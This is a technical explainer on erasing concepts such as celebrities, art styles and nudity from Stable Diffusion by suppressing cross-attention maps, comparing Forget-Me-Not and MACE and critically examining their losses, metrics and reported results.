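# Erasing a concept from an image generator by suppressing its cross-attention maps

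## How a prompt reaches the image through cross-attention

Concept erasure alters a trained text-to-image model so that it no longer produces a chosen person, object, artistic style or kind of content. It can be used to keep celebrities out of fabricated photographs, protect artists' work and prevent explicit images. The obvious alternative is to retrain the model on cleaner data, but according to *MACE* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), this would take more than 150,000 GPU hours for Stable Diffusion, an openly released image generator. Retraining may also fail to remove the concept, since version 2.0 of Stable Diffusion still produced explicit images even though its developers had filtered the training data. Filtering the output takes less compute, but anyone who has the code can turn the filter off.

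Several methods change the model's weights, and some of them act on the link between a word and the image it produces. *Forget-Me-Not* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) trains the network to stop responding to the words that name the unwanted concept, called the target concept. The link runs through the network's cross-attention layers, so what those layers compute limits what this training can change.

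### The denoiser and its timesteps

A diffusion model makes an image by removing noise. In training, developers add a random amount of noise to a picture and have a network predict that noise. The trained network can then start from noise alone and gradually produce a new image. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) moved this process out of pixel space. An autoencoder first compresses the picture to a smaller grid of numbers, called the latent, and the noising and denoising happen there. Stable Diffusion 1.x uses this design, compressing a picture of 512 by 512 pixels to a grid of 64 by 64 cells with four numbers in each.

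If z₀ is the latent of a training picture and ε is random noise, the noisy version at timestep t is

zₜ = √ᾱₜ z₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) ε

where ᾱₜ falls from nearly one to nearly zero as t rises. Training draws t at random and adjusts the weights to minimise ‖ε − ε̂(zₜ, t, c)‖², the squared gap between the true noise and the network's prediction ε̂, given the encoded prompt c.

A network called the denoiser makes this prediction. In Stable Diffusion 1.x it is a U-Net, which shrinks the grid through several coarser resolutions and then expands it again. Since a large t means a lot of noise, generation runs from the largest timestep down towards zero, usually skipping most of the values in between. In *Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2024) followed Stable Diffusion 1.5 through 50 steps and found that it sets the overall shape in the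 first few steps and adds texture and detail afterwards.

At each step, the sampler normally runs the denoiser twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty text, and amplifies the difference between the two predictions. According to the textbook *Generative Models* (2026), the U-Net's residual blocks add the timestep to the image features, while the prompt enters through cross-attention.

### The 77 positions of a prompt

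Before denoising starts, a text encoder converts the prompt into vectors. Stable Diffusion 1.x uses the text encoder from CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and returns a vector of 768 numbers for each of 77 positions. *Get What You Want, Not What You Don't* (Li, van de Weijer and colleagues, 2024) describes the layout as a start token, then the tokens of the prompt, then end tokens up to the last position. If each word is one token, the prompt "monkey with hat walking" fills one start position, four word positions and 72 end positions. The first end token closes the prompt and the other 71 are padding. In a prompt that names a target concept, the tokens that make up the name are the target tokens. A first name and surname take at least two.

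Inside the encoder, a causal mask limits text self-attention so that each token draws only on itself and the tokens before it. The vector for "hat" therefore depends on "monkey", but removing "hat" from the prompt would not change the vector for "monkey". The start token has nothing before it, so its vector is the same for every prompt. The end token comes after all the words, and *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, uses its vector to represent the whole text.

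Language models normally apply a second mask that keeps information out of the padding. CLIP's encoder omits this mask, as *Uncovering the Text Embedding in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) points out, so the padding also takes up information from the prompt. A name can therefore leave information about what it names at positions other than its own.

### Queries, keys and values

The 77 vectors go to every cross-attention layer of the denoiser, and they stay the same from layer to layer and from step to step. The layer also holds a feature vector for each position of the image grid at its resolution. It applies three learned matrices: W_Q turns each image feature into a query, W_K turns each token's vector into a key, and W_V turns that same token vector into a value. With the queries, keys and values stacked as Q, K and V, and d the length of a query or key, Rombach and colleagues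 give the layer's output as

softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

For one image position i and one token j, the softmax yields the weight

Aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √d)

where the sum runs over all 77 tokens. The position then receives Σⱼ Aᵢⱼvⱼ, a weighted average of the values. To say that an image position attends to a token means only that this weight is large.

The denominator makes the 77 weights at each position sum to one, so any weight one token loses goes to the others. Suppose a position gives 0.92 to the start token, 0.04 to "monkey" and 0.04 to the other 75 tokens combined. If training drives the score of "monkey" far down and leaves the other scores unchanged, the start token's weight rises to about 0.96 and the combined weight of the other 75 barely changes. Such a large weight on the start token is realistic. When Yi and colleagues averaged the weights over many prompts, the start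 token had more than 0.9 throughout, although it carries no information about the prompt, and the words and end tokens shared the rest.

A token's key, matched against the queries, determines where in the image the token receives weight, and its value determines what it contributes there. The formula for Aᵢⱼ does not include the values, so a layer can give a token very little weight and still hold a value for it that would produce the object if the weight were restored.

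In *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control*, Hertz, Mokady and colleagues (2022) separated the effects of the attention weights and the values in Google's Imagen. They generated an image from the prompt "lemon cake", then generated another from a prompt for a different cake, reusing the original attention weights but taking the values from the new prompt. The composition stayed the same and the cake changed. But when they kept the weights from a bicycle image through every step and prompted for a car, the result was a bicycle, so the weights evidently convey some of an object's shape as well as its location.

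### What a cross-attention map shows

A token's cross-attention map is the grid of weights that the token receives at each image position. In a layer with a 16 by 16 grid, the map has 256 entries. These entries need not sum to one, because the weights sum to one across tokens at each position, so a token's weights can be low everywhere or high everywhere.

Generating one image produces many maps per token, one for each combination of layer, timestep and attention head. Heads are attention computations that a layer runs in parallel, each with its own matrices. In *What the DAAM*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022) enlarged these maps to the size of the image and added up the maps for each word. For the prompt "monkey with hat walking", this produces separate heat maps for "monkey", "hat" and "walking", which can be laid over the image to show where each word received the most attention.

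To test whether such maps are accurate, Tang and colleagues had Stable Diffusion 2.0 generate images from ordinary captions and outlined the objects by hand. They compared each outline with the area where the noun's map exceeded 40 per cent of its own maximum. They scored the match by intersection over union, which is the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover. On common kinds of object the maps scored 64.8 out of 100, compared with 20.4 for marking the whole picture as the object and 84.0 for a network trained specifically to outline objects. That is a close fit for a by-product of image generation. Hertz and colleagues had already seen the pattern in Imagen, where the pixels of a bear attend to the word "bear". In Stable Diffusion 1.5, Yi and colleagues found that the maps approach the outlines of the finished image within the early steps.

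A token's map tends to cover the place where its object appears, and the erasure losses rely on this. The pattern holds less well for words that name no object. Tang and colleagues found that the maps of descriptive adjectives extend far beyond the region of the noun they modify, and that changing only the adjective altered the entire scene. An artist's name probably behaves more like such an adjective than like "monkey", so its map would have no obvious region to cover.

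Researchers still use cross-attention maps for editing and interpretation, as *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models* (2026) describes. *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (2026) builds on the finding that heads respond to different visual concepts, and that averaging over all heads hides these differences.

The direct forerunner of erasure also came from image editing. Hertz and colleagues multiplied one word's map by a chosen number, which made a ball more or less fluffy without changing the rest of the prompt. Erasure by attention suppression trains a similar reduction into the model's weights, either over the whole map, as in Forget-Me-Not, or only inside the region that shows the target, as in MACE. Lu and colleagues reason that a concept that appears in an image must have strongly influenced some patches, so its tokens should have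 high attention weights there, and suppressing those weights should keep the concept out of the image. This inference is sound only if the concept reaches the image through the target tokens alone, and the residual information at other positions is a reason to doubt that.

Image self-attention can also spread the prompt's influence. It uses the same formula as cross-attention, but the queries, keys and values all come from the image features, so image positions exchange information with one another without using the prompt directly. According to Yi and colleagues, each basic block of the U-Net contains a residual module, a self-attention module and a cross-attention module. Information that one image position gets from the prompt through cross-attention can therefore spread to other positions in the next block. Cross-attention runs only from tokens to image positions. Stable Diffusion 3 and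 FLUX instead use joint attention, in which, as *Padding Tone* (2025) explains, text and image representations update each other in a shared layer.

### Judging an erasure, and two tools

Lu and colleagues set three criteria for success. Efficacy means that prompts containing the target phrase no longer produce the concept, though the images should still look natural and may show something more generic in its place. Generality extends the demand to synonyms: a model that refuses "airplane" and draws one for "aircraft" fails it. Specificity requires that prompts unrelated to the target give much the same images as before. The last two pull against each other, especially where names overlap. Erasing Bill Clinton should leave other people called Bill or Clinton intact. (In Zhang and colleagues "generality" has a different sense, the range of concepts to which a method applies.)

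Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which *LoRA* (2021) introduced for language models, makes large models easier to change. It freezes a weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and D, so that the layer computes with W + BD. For a 768 by 320 matrix, a rank-4 addition BD has 4,352 trainable numbers instead of 245,760. Lu and colleagues train one such addition per target concept on the key and value matrices of the cross-attention layers.

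Textual inversion takes a few pictures of something and searches for a new token embedding that makes the model reproduce them, without changing the model's weights. *An Image is Worth One Word* (2022) introduced the technique and describes the result as a pseudo-word that users can place in ordinary sentences. Before erasure training, textual inversion can specify a target that has no clear name, and afterwards it can search for an embedding that still produces the concept when its name no longer does.

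The second use matters for defining erasure, because efficacy, generality and specificity all concern how the model responds to prompts that people would write. Zhang and colleagues reject the simplest method, deleting the name from the vocabulary, because they argue that inversion can recover the concept and nothing has really been forgotten. Yet they define concept forgetting as "the disentanglement of concept prompts and visual contents", which describes breaking a link and leaves open what happens to the visual content. Lu and colleagues set a stronger goal, a model that cannot depict the target. But both methods train on the same quantity, the attention that image positions give to the target tokens. It is unclear whether a denoiser that stops attending to a word has lost the concept or only the link between the two.

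## Forget-Me-Not and the attention re-steering loss

Zhang and colleagues first described Forget-Me-Not in a University of Oregon report in March 2023. They released a preprint later that year and presented a revised version at a workshop of the computer-vision conference CVPR in June 2024. All three versions rely on the attention re-steering loss, which is the sum of the squared attention weights on the target tokens. As far as the authors knew, nobody had fine-tuned a text-to-image model on its attention weights before.

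### One training step

Training needs an encoded prompt that contains the target, a list of the positions that hold the target tokens, and a few reference images of the target. The images can be photographs or the model's own output. In the preprint, Zhang and colleagues set out the procedure as Algorithm 1, which repeats these steps:

1. Draw a timestep t at random, with every timestep equally likely, and a fresh sample of noise ε.
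2. Pick a reference image, and a prompt with its list of target positions.
3. Add the noise to the image in the proportion that belongs to t, using the same formula as ordinary training.
4. Run the denoiser once on the noisy image and the prompt, and keep all the cross-attention maps it computes on the way.
5. Take the weights on the target tokens from every map, square them and add them up.
6. Adjust the network's trainable weights slightly in the direction that lowers this sum.

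The quantity in step 5 is

L = Σₗ Σᵢ Σⱼ (Aˡᵢⱼ)²

where l runs over the maps, i over the image positions in each map, and j over the target tokens only. Stable Diffusion's U-Net has 16 cross-attention layers at several resolutions, and the loss draws on all of them. A layer with a 64 by 64 grid contributes 4,096 terms per target token and attention head, while one with an 8 by 8 grid contributes 64. Squaring makes the largest weights count most. A position that gives "Musk" a weight of 0.2 adds 0.04 to the loss, and one that gives it 0.02 adds only 0.0004.

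The loss function in Zhang and colleagues' released code, as quoted in a post on the developer site CSDN, differs slightly from the formula because it takes the square root of the sum. Both versions reach their minimum at zero, and for any one batch the square root changes only the size of the gradient, not its direction.

The reference images affect the loss only through the queries, since the keys come from the prompt, but the choice of images still seems to matter a great deal. Zhang and colleagues targeted the word "apple" using a few generated pictures of the fruit as references. After training, one image showed a fruit resembling an orange and another showed the logo of the company Apple, while the backgrounds changed little. In a separate experiment, they targeted the company so that the prompt "apple shape" would bring out other meanings. Both senses share a word, so the reference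 images presumably determined which one the training suppressed.

### The positions that count

The loss targets the positions of the concept's own tokens. In the university report, the loop runs over the "token indices" of the target concept. In the workshop version, Zhang and colleagues sum over the columns of each map from the concept's first token to its last. For "a photo of Elon Musk", this includes the name but not "a photo of", the start token, the end token or the padding.

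Zhang and colleagues' public code lets users extend this range with a setting called `use_pooler`. According to the README, it adds the end token (their "pooler token") to the loss. The README lists no such setting for the padding, although the padding also carries information from the prompt. The papers do not report whether `use_pooler` was on in the experiments, so the published results cannot show how much the end token matters.

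In the README, Zhang and colleagues also suggest restricting the loss to part of the image. For example, a user erasing a person's identity could outline the face and count only the attention weights inside it. They report no experiment on this, but MACE later based its loss on the same idea.

### Training without a denoising loss

Ordinary training would now compare the network's noise prediction with ε. Forget-Me-Not's denoiser still makes that prediction in step 4, but the method doesn't use it. Zhang and colleagues stress that the objective uses only the attention weights.

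Forget-Me-Not includes a baseline, naive fine-tuning, that helps explain why the method doesn't use the denoising loss. The baseline keeps that loss and pairs the target's name with unrelated pictures. The researchers trained "Johnny Depp" on images generated from "a photo of man". This replaced Depp, but visual details of the training pictures also appeared in images of Batman, Bill Gates and Taylor Swift. The attention re-steering loss avoids this kind of spread because it gives the model no new picture to learn.

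Forget-Me-Not also requires no replacement concept. In the workshop version, Zhang and colleagues contrast this with Ablating Concepts, a method by Kumari and colleagues that retrains a model to draw, for example, "a cat" when the prompt asks for "a grumpy cat". Someone has to choose the substitute, and a poor choice affects the images. When Zhang and colleagues used Ablating Concepts to erase "french horn" with "instrument" as the substitute, the model drew a violin instead, because violins dominate what Stable Diffusion draws for "instrument". They also tested ESD, a method by Gandikota and colleagues that steers the noise prediction away from the target, and it damaged images of violins as well. Forget-Me-Not removed the features of the French horn and left the violin recognisable. The comparison covers only one pair of instruments, so it is more useful as an illustration of how the methods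 differ than as a ranking.

Without the denoising loss, no term in L rewards good images or protects other prompts. A network in which every image position gave all its attention weight to the start token would have a loss of zero, but it would ignore the prompt. The main protection against this kind of damage is to stop training early. Algorithm 1 in the preprint runs "until Concept forgotten", which leaves the decision to whoever is looking at the images. The workshop version uses a fixed number of steps instead.

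### The fallback image and a second loss

The workshop version adds a test that involves no training. Zhang and colleagues used the prompt "a photo of Elon Musk" and set the attention weights on the name to zero during image generation. The model produced a middle-aged man who was not Musk. They call this the model's natural fallback, meaning what it generates once the target has faded.

Forget-Me-Not also discusses why the model still drew a middle-aged man and not, for instance, a woman. It attributes this to tokens sharing information inside the text encoder, so that suppressing a name does not remove all of its meaning. The causal mask limits where the remaining information can be. "A photo of" comes before the name, so those tokens cannot contain anything about it. If the man's age and sex came from the prompt, that information must have come through the end token or the padding, which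 the loss does not suppress by default.

Zhang and colleagues then turn these fallback images into training data. Each pair consists of an image x₀ of the target and a counterpart x̃₀, generated with the attention on the target set to zero. The denoiser receives a noisy version of x₀, and from its noise prediction ε̂ they estimate the clean image:

x̂₀ = (xₜ − √(1 − ᾱₜ) ε̂) / √ᾱₜ

The new loss, the visual denoising loss, is the mean squared difference between x̂₀ and x̃₀. It trains the denoiser to recover the anonymous man from a noisy picture of Musk. The two pictures share most of their minor structure, so training should concentrate on their differences. In effect, this brings back a replacement, but the model supplies it, so the user does not have to choose one.

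The authors write that the two losses work separately or together, but they include no ablation that isolates the new one. The workshop version also repeats the preprint's Memorization Scores to the third decimal place, so the new loss probably wasn't used to produce them. The public code probably doesn't include the new loss either, since the last recorded change to Zhang and colleagues' repository dates from July 2023, eleven months before the workshop.

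### Finding the target by textual inversion

Some targets have no usable name. A style may exist only as a set of pictures, or a description may be too vague to identify one thing. For these, Zhang and colleagues add an optional stage before the forgetting, called concept inversion. They run textual inversion on the reference images and put the resulting tokens into an ordinary prompt. The attention re-steering loss then suppresses attention to those tokens instead of a word.

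Inversion can help even when the concept has a name, because the name is usually associated with more than the concept itself. "Elon Musk" may evoke a pose, a suit or a stage as well as a face, and suppressing the name affects all of them. An embedding fitted to the reference images can be more precise. In the paper's sample images, the model trained with inversion kept more of the original poses and details than the one trained on the name.

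The result was reversed for "airplane". With the same settings except for the token embeddings, training on the word erased the concept and training on the inverted tokens did not. Zhang and colleagues suspect that minimising attention to these tokens quickly breaks the model's ability to generate images. They did not test this explanation, and in the workshop version they drop it and note only that performance varies between concepts. According to the README, the prompt templates, the starting tokens and the number of tokens all affect the result of inversion, and therefore the forgetting.

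Results may also be uneven because users will type the ordinary name, while the loss acts on attention to the inverted tokens. The erasure carries over only if the altered network treats the two sets of vectors alike. It evidently did for Musk, since the images generated from his name changed too, but the loss doesn't guarantee this for other concepts.

### Which weights to train, and for how long

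The loss always comes from the cross-attention layers, but training can reduce it by changing any weight that influences those layers. Zhang and colleagues compared training the whole U-Net with training only the cross-attention layers, changing no other setting except the number of steps. Both approaches could erase a concept, but training the whole U-Net tended to ruin the model's images after fewer steps, and with "broccoli" the model collapsed before the vegetable disappeared. The comparison also included Van Gogh's style and used images of Elon Musk to check whether an unrelated concept had survived.

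Training only the cross-attention layers limits the damage to other prompts, plausibly because the full U-Net has many more ways to lower the loss, including changes to the image features that every prompt relies on and from which the layers compute their queries. It does not prevent the damage, because each layer uses the same matrices for all words.

The preprint reports that forgetting a concept can take "as few as 35" optimisation steps, or about 30 seconds, and gives Elon Musk as an example. Other concepts may need far more steps. The ablation shows broccoli after 35, 70 and 350 steps and Van Gogh's style after 70, 350 and 550. At the same pace, 550 steps would take about eight minutes, still very little compared with retraining. The 30 seconds probably excludes concept inversion, since Forget-Me-Not describes that as an overhead that comes before the forgetting.

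### Evidence from sample images

Most of the evidence is pictures. For each concept, Zhang and colleagues show four images from the original Stable Diffusion and three generated from the same prompt after the erasure. They erased both Elon Musk and Taylor Swift from one model. Neither is recognisable afterwards, but "Elon Musk" still produces a man and "Taylor Swift" a woman. After the styles of Van Gogh and Picasso are erased, the prompts produce paintings in a new style.

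The authors generated images of a man, a woman, Bill Gates and Emma Watson to see what else had changed. Most were well preserved, though those of the man and Bill Gates changed slightly in pose and style. The authors take this as a sign that erasure affects closely related concepts more than distant ones.

Forget-Me-Not also tries to remove nudity from Stable Diffusion 2.1. It trains on eight images generated with the prompt "a photo of naked", which reliably produced nude figures. The paper shows four examples from after training, and none contains nudity. In one, a group of smiling women replaces a naked man. In another, the figure is gone from the scene, and in the other two, the person wears clothes.

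These pictures show that the method can work. They support its efficacy for the prompts shown and its specificity for a handful of neighbouring concepts. They cannot give a failure rate, because three images per prompt would easily miss a face that returns in one image out of ten. Generality is barely tested. Forget-Me-Not notes that nobody can list every prompt and synonym for a concept, yet its nudity experiment uses the same prompt for training and testing. Numerical comparisons came later. In one, Lu and colleagues report that MACE outperformed earlier methods on all four kinds of erasure they tried.

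### The Memorization Score

The authors' own numerical measure, the Memorization Score, uses textual inversion to estimate how closely a name still matches its pictures. To compute it for Elon Musk, Zhang and colleagues pass the prompt "Elon Musk" through the text encoder and keep the vector of the end token, e_ref. They then apply textual inversion to a small set of photographs of him, once with the original model and once with the altered one. Passing the inverted tokens through the same encoder gives two more end-token vectors, e_orig and e_forget. The scores before and after forgetting are

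cos(e_ref, e_orig) and cos(e_ref, e_forget)

where the cosine is one for vectors that point the same way and zero for vectors at right angles. A fall counts as forgetting. Inversion starts from random choices and does not return the same embedding every time, so the authors average five runs.

The workshop version adds CLIP scores, which measure how well the generated images match their prompt. Zhang and colleagues interpret a lower CLIP score as successful forgetting too, but they want only a moderate drop, because a model that has forgotten corgis should still draw a dog.

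| Concept | Memorization Score before | After | Fall | CLIP score before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh | 0.916 | 0.684 | 0.232 | 0.274 | 0.233 |
| Apple | 0.696 | 0.493 | 0.203 | 0.267 | 0.258 |
| Google | 0.940 | 0.811 | 0.129 | 0.216 | 0.209 |
| Mickey Mouse | 0.948 | 0.836 | 0.112 | 0.304 | 0.269 |
| Elon Musk | 0.943 | 0.848 | 0.095 | 0.308 | 0.285 |
| Zebra | 0.972 | 0.899 | 0.073 | 0.312 | 0.310 |
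| Horse | 0.877 | 0.808 | 0.069 | 0.275 | 0.266 |

All seven Memorization Scores fall, but it is hard to say whether the falls are large. The angle between the name and the inverted embedding widens from about 19 to 32 degrees for Musk and from about 24 to 47 degrees for Van Gogh. Yet the untouched model scores only 0.696 on "apple", about the same as the altered model scores on Van Gogh. A score near 0.7 can therefore result from the supposed erasure of a concept or from a word having two meanings. The CLIP scores, which measure how well an image matches its prompt, are another reason for caution. The zebra's score drops by just 0.002, which is little evidence that the concept was erased.

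The measure also appears to depend heavily on how the inversion is set up. In the university report, Zhang and colleagues gave Musk a score of 0.863 before forgetting and 0.585 after. The first score describes the unaltered model, so the erasure cannot explain why it is 0.080 lower than the later score of 0.943. That difference is almost as large as Musk's fall of 0.095 in the table. Musk's fall was smaller in the later version, while Mickey Mouse's grew from 0.027 to 0.112. Without the spread over the five runs, or scores for concepts that the training was not meant to affect, a reader cannot tell how much of a fall comes from forgetting.

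An even larger problem is that the score measures how far the inverted embedding lies from Musk's name, but not whether that embedding makes the altered model draw him. The score falls if the model can still draw Musk from an embedding some distance away, but it may also fall if the model cannot draw him at all and the search ends somewhere arbitrary. It therefore cannot show whether the model has lost the concept or only its link to the name. Later recovery tests instead examine the images that such embeddings produce.

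### Forgetting as separation

Each version defines forgetting differently, and the later definitions are less strict. In the university report, a model has forgotten a concept when prompts that used to produce it no longer do, while other concepts keep their quality. The preprint describes forgetting as separating concept prompts from visual content. In the workshop version, the aim is to weaken the strong correlation between a concept and its expected appearance. None of these definitions requires the network to lose the ability to draw the target concept.

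That is enough for some purposes. Zhang and colleagues describe one they call concept correction, in which one meaning of a prompt crowds out the others. "James Bond" almost always produced Daniel Craig, and once they suppressed him, other Bond actors appeared. "A photo of a mango" produced dogs, apparently because people give their pets that name and post pictures of them. The usual remedy is a negative prompt, a list of things the sampler should avoid, but excluding dogs is of little use when cats are called Mango too, and even excluding "animal" still gave dogs and cats. With Forget-Me-Not, the prompt produced the fruit. Breaking the link between the word and the pets was enough here because the model should still be able to draw dogs.

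Erasing a celebrity or explicit content serves a different purpose, because the worry is that someone will produce the image by any means available. The preprint still uses the same loss, score and definition for both purposes.

Forget-Me-Not reports two limitations. The method struggles to identify and forget abstract concepts, which is consistent with the diffuse attention maps of descriptive words. It may also need manual tuning for each concept, and the README lists the number of steps and the learning rate as the settings to adjust. With a long list of targets, choosing those settings and checking the images could take much longer than the 30 seconds of training.

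## MACE and the masked attention loss

Adjusting Forget-Me-Not by hand for each concept is impractical for a list of a hundred names. Lu and colleagues designed MACE (mass concept erasure) for lists of that length. The user supplies a trained model and the phrases to erase, but doesn't need to supply synonyms or any of the original training images. MACE changes only the key and value matrices of the cross-attention layers, leaving the text encoder and the query matrices unchanged.

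MACE first uses closed-form refinement to adjust the cross-attention projection matrices so that the words around a target concept carry less information about it. It then trains with the masked attention loss, separately for each concept, to suppress the target tokens themselves. A final calculation merges the results into a single set of matrices.

### Refining the keys and values of surrounding words

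Lu and colleagues found that the information about a concept that remains in surrounding words can be enough to bring the concept back. In "the airplane at sunset", the word "sunset" comes after "airplane", so its vector contains some information about the airplane, whereas in "the sky at sunset" it contains some about the sky. The refinement changes the key matrix so that "sunset" in the first prompt gets roughly the key it would have had in the second. The opening "the" comes before "airplane", so its vector is the same in both prompts and needs no correction.

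Let fᵢ be the vector of a surrounding word in a prompt with the target, gᵢ the vector of the same word once a replacement has taken the target's place, and pⱼ the vectors of text that the model should go on treating as before. If W is the original key matrix, the refined matrix W′ minimises

Σᵢ ‖W′fᵢ − W gᵢ‖² + λ₁ Σⱼ ‖W′pⱼ − W pⱼ‖²

The first sum moves the surrounding words to their new keys, the second holds everything else in place, and λ₁ sets the balance. The value matrix goes through the same calculation. Because the expression is quadratic in W′, setting its derivative to zero gives a linear equation with an exact solution:

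W′ = (Σᵢ W gᵢfᵢᵀ + λ₁ Σⱼ W pⱼpⱼᵀ) (Σᵢ fᵢfᵢᵀ + λ₁ Σⱼ pⱼpⱼᵀ)⁻¹

The stage is called closed-form because it takes one calculation and no gradient training. The inverse exists as long as the vectors fᵢ and pⱼ together span all 768 dimensions, which is very likely because the pⱼ come by default from MS-COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs with captions. The sums over the pⱼ do not depend on the target, so developers can compute them once and reuse them.

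The MS-COCO captions mention everyday objects such as cats, dogs and airplanes, so preserving the captions would work against erasing those objects. When the target is an object, Lu and colleagues therefore replace the second sum with ‖W′ − W‖², which keeps the new matrix close to the old one. For celebrities and artists, they keep the captions and add the names of people to be preserved, with a separate weight.

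This stage is meant to leave the target phrase's own keys and values unchanged, because the phrase may share words with concepts the model should keep. The objective has no term for changing them, but one matrix produces the keys of all tokens, so correcting the key for "sunset" may still slightly shift the key for "airplane".

MACE also requires someone to choose a replacement concept, a step that Forget-Me-Not had removed. In their diagram of the method, Lu and colleagues replace "airplane" with "sky". In the experiments, they assigned generic scenes to the object classes at random, so "airplane" became "ground", and "automobile", "dog" and "truck" became "sky". Celebrities became "a person", artists' names became "art", and the words for nudity became "a person wearing clothes".

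### The loss inside the mask

The refined model still has the target tokens, and training now suppresses attention to them. For each concept, Lu and colleagues generate eight images with the original Stable Diffusion 1.4. They pass each image to Grounded-SAM, a program that finds the object named in a text and traces its outline. The result is a mask M, a grid with ones where the target appears and zeros elsewhere. A training step then adds noise to one of the images, runs the refined denoiser on it, collects the cross-attention maps of the target tokens and multiplies each map by the mask. The loss is

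L = Σₗ Σᵢ Mᵢ Σⱼ (Aˡᵢⱼ)²

where l runs over the layers, i over the image positions and j over the target tokens. Without Mᵢ, this would be the attention re-steering loss of Forget-Me-Not. Suppose an airplane fills 64 of the 256 positions in a 16 by 16 grid. Forget-Me-Not would count the weight on "airplane" at all 256 positions, while MACE counts only the 64, so attention to the word from the surrounding sky adds nothing to the loss.

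The mask is used only during training, where it controls which image features are compared with the altered key for "airplane". During image generation, the model uses that same key at every position, including those where no airplane would have appeared. Restricting the loss to features of the target seems likely to reduce damage elsewhere, but Lu and colleagues do not report a run without the mask. In the instructions for their code, they warn only that performance might suffer if the masks are imprecise or missing. They also do not explain what the mask covers for an artist's style, which has no outline to trace.

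All the published experiments use LoRA additions of rank 1, the smallest possible. For a 768 by 320 matrix, this leaves 1,088 trainable numbers. Each concept gets 50 gradient updates, except in the nudity experiment, which uses 120. Training the key and value matrices together worked better overall than training either kind alone.

Like Forget-Me-Not, MACE has no denoising loss, so this stage does not reward good images. The small additions and the short training limit how far the model can drift. MACE applies its preservation terms, which Forget-Me-Not lacks, before and after this stage.

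### Sparing the early timesteps

Forget-Me-Not selects every timestep with equal probability. Lu and colleagues object that this disturbs the early part of generation, when images of different concepts still look alike. A portrait of Paul Walker and one of Paul Wesley both begin as the vague outline of a face. The face becomes one man or the other only after a turning point. Changing the model's predictions before that point could affect everyone called Paul, even if the user wants to erase only Walker.

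MACE therefore draws the timestep t from the density

ξ(t) = (1/Z) [σ(γ(t − 200)) − σ(γ(t − 400))]

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), γ is 0.05 and Z makes the total probability one. The curve is nearly flat in the middle, falls to half its height at 200 and 400, and is close to zero below 100 and above 500. About 86 per cent of draws land between 200 and 400, compared with 20 per cent if all 1,000 timesteps were equally likely. During generation, this window opens when the sampler has covered about 60 per cent of the range.

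This choice protects the early steps only indirectly. The key and value matrices do not take the timestep as an input, so a new key for "Paul" applies at every step. The sampling fits the change to image features that already resemble a particular person, in the hope that vaguer features will respond to it less. Lu and colleagues report that the gain is small unless the list of names is long and the names overlap.

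Researchers do not agree on which timesteps matter most. *EraseAnything++* (2026), which works on a newer kind of generator, compares the attention features of a target, its synonym and unrelated concepts. It takes the maps from early, noisy timesteps, on the grounds that semantic structure is most prominent there.

### Fusing many erasures into one model

Training produces one set of low-rank additions for each concept. The simplest way to combine these sets is a weighted sum whose weights add up to one. With a hundred concepts and equal weights, each set would shrink to a hundredth of its trained size, and every prompt would pass through all hundred.

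Lu and colleagues instead look for a single matrix that reproduces what each addition does to its own target. Let ΔWᵢ be the addition for concept i, and uᵢⱼ the vectors of its target phrase. The fused matrix W* minimises

Σᵢ Σⱼ ‖W*uᵢⱼ − (W′ + ΔWᵢ)uᵢⱼ‖² + λ₂ Σⱼ ‖W*pⱼ − W pⱼ‖²

For the tokens of "Bill Clinton", W* should give nearly the same keys as the model trained to erase Clinton, and for those of "Elon Musk", nearly the same keys as the model trained to erase Musk. The second term keeps the treatment of preserved text close to that of the original model. As with the refinement, one matrix calculation gives W*. The resulting model is the same size as the original and has no separate module that a user could switch off.

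The calculation needs only linear layers and text vectors, so it doesn't require a U-Net. *MOSAIC* (2026) adapts it to the weights of a diffusion transformer, a newer type of denoiser, to use MACE as a baseline there.

### Ten classes of object

Lu and colleagues' main test on objects used the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a standard image-recognition dataset. For each method, they made ten copies of Stable Diffusion 1.4, each with a different class erased. From every copy they generated 200 images of the erased class, 600 from three synonyms (for "airplane", these were "aircraft", "plane" and "jet") and 1,800 of the nine other classes. Each prompt had the form "a photo of the airplane". CLIP then classified the images. If a method works, accuracy should be low on the erased class and its synonyms, and high on the other classes.

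The comparison includes Ablating Concepts, ESD and Unified Concept Editing (UCE). UCE changes the key and value matrices in closed form so that the model treats the target's name like another phrase. The table gives average percentages over the ten classes.

| Method | Erased class | Synonyms | Other classes | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 98.63 | 83.64 | 98.63 | – |
| Forget-Me-Not | 96.96 | 82.56 | 96.73 | 6.13 |
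| Ablating Concepts | 98.34 | 83.38 | 98.56 | 3.63 |
| ESD (ESD-u variant) | 18.27 | 16.26 | 86.76 | 83.69 |
| UCE | 13.54 | 23.18 | 98.45 | 85.48 |
| MACE | 8.49 | 10.53 | 97.35 | 92.61 |

The first two accuracies are subtracted from 100, and the harmonic mean then combines all three criteria. One low score reduces the mean sharply, so Forget-Me-Not scores 6.13 even though it leaves the other classes almost intact.

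Forget-Me-Not barely erased anything in this test. CLIP recognised 96.06 per cent of the airplanes before the erasure and 96.76 per cent after it. The largest effect was on frogs, where accuracy fell from 99.93 to 91.60 per cent. Lu and colleagues write that Forget-Me-Not and Ablating Concepts can remove specific features of a subject but do not stop the model from producing it.

These rows need some caution. Lu and colleagues ran the earlier methods at their recommended settings, although Forget-Me-Not may need tuning for each concept. For MACE, they varied λ₁ by class, from 0.1 for trucks to 1,000 for airplanes, cats and ships. Because they fitted MACE to each target but not Forget-Me-Not, the results don't rule out erasing an airplane with the attention re-steering loss.

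UCE has no attention loss, yet it reduced accuracy on the erased class to 13.54 per cent and preserved the other classes slightly better than MACE did. Remapping keys and values can evidently produce much of the erasure effect on a plain prompt. MACE's clearest advantage over UCE is on synonyms, where CLIP still recognised the erased class in 23.18 per cent of UCE's images, compared with 10.53 per cent of MACE's.

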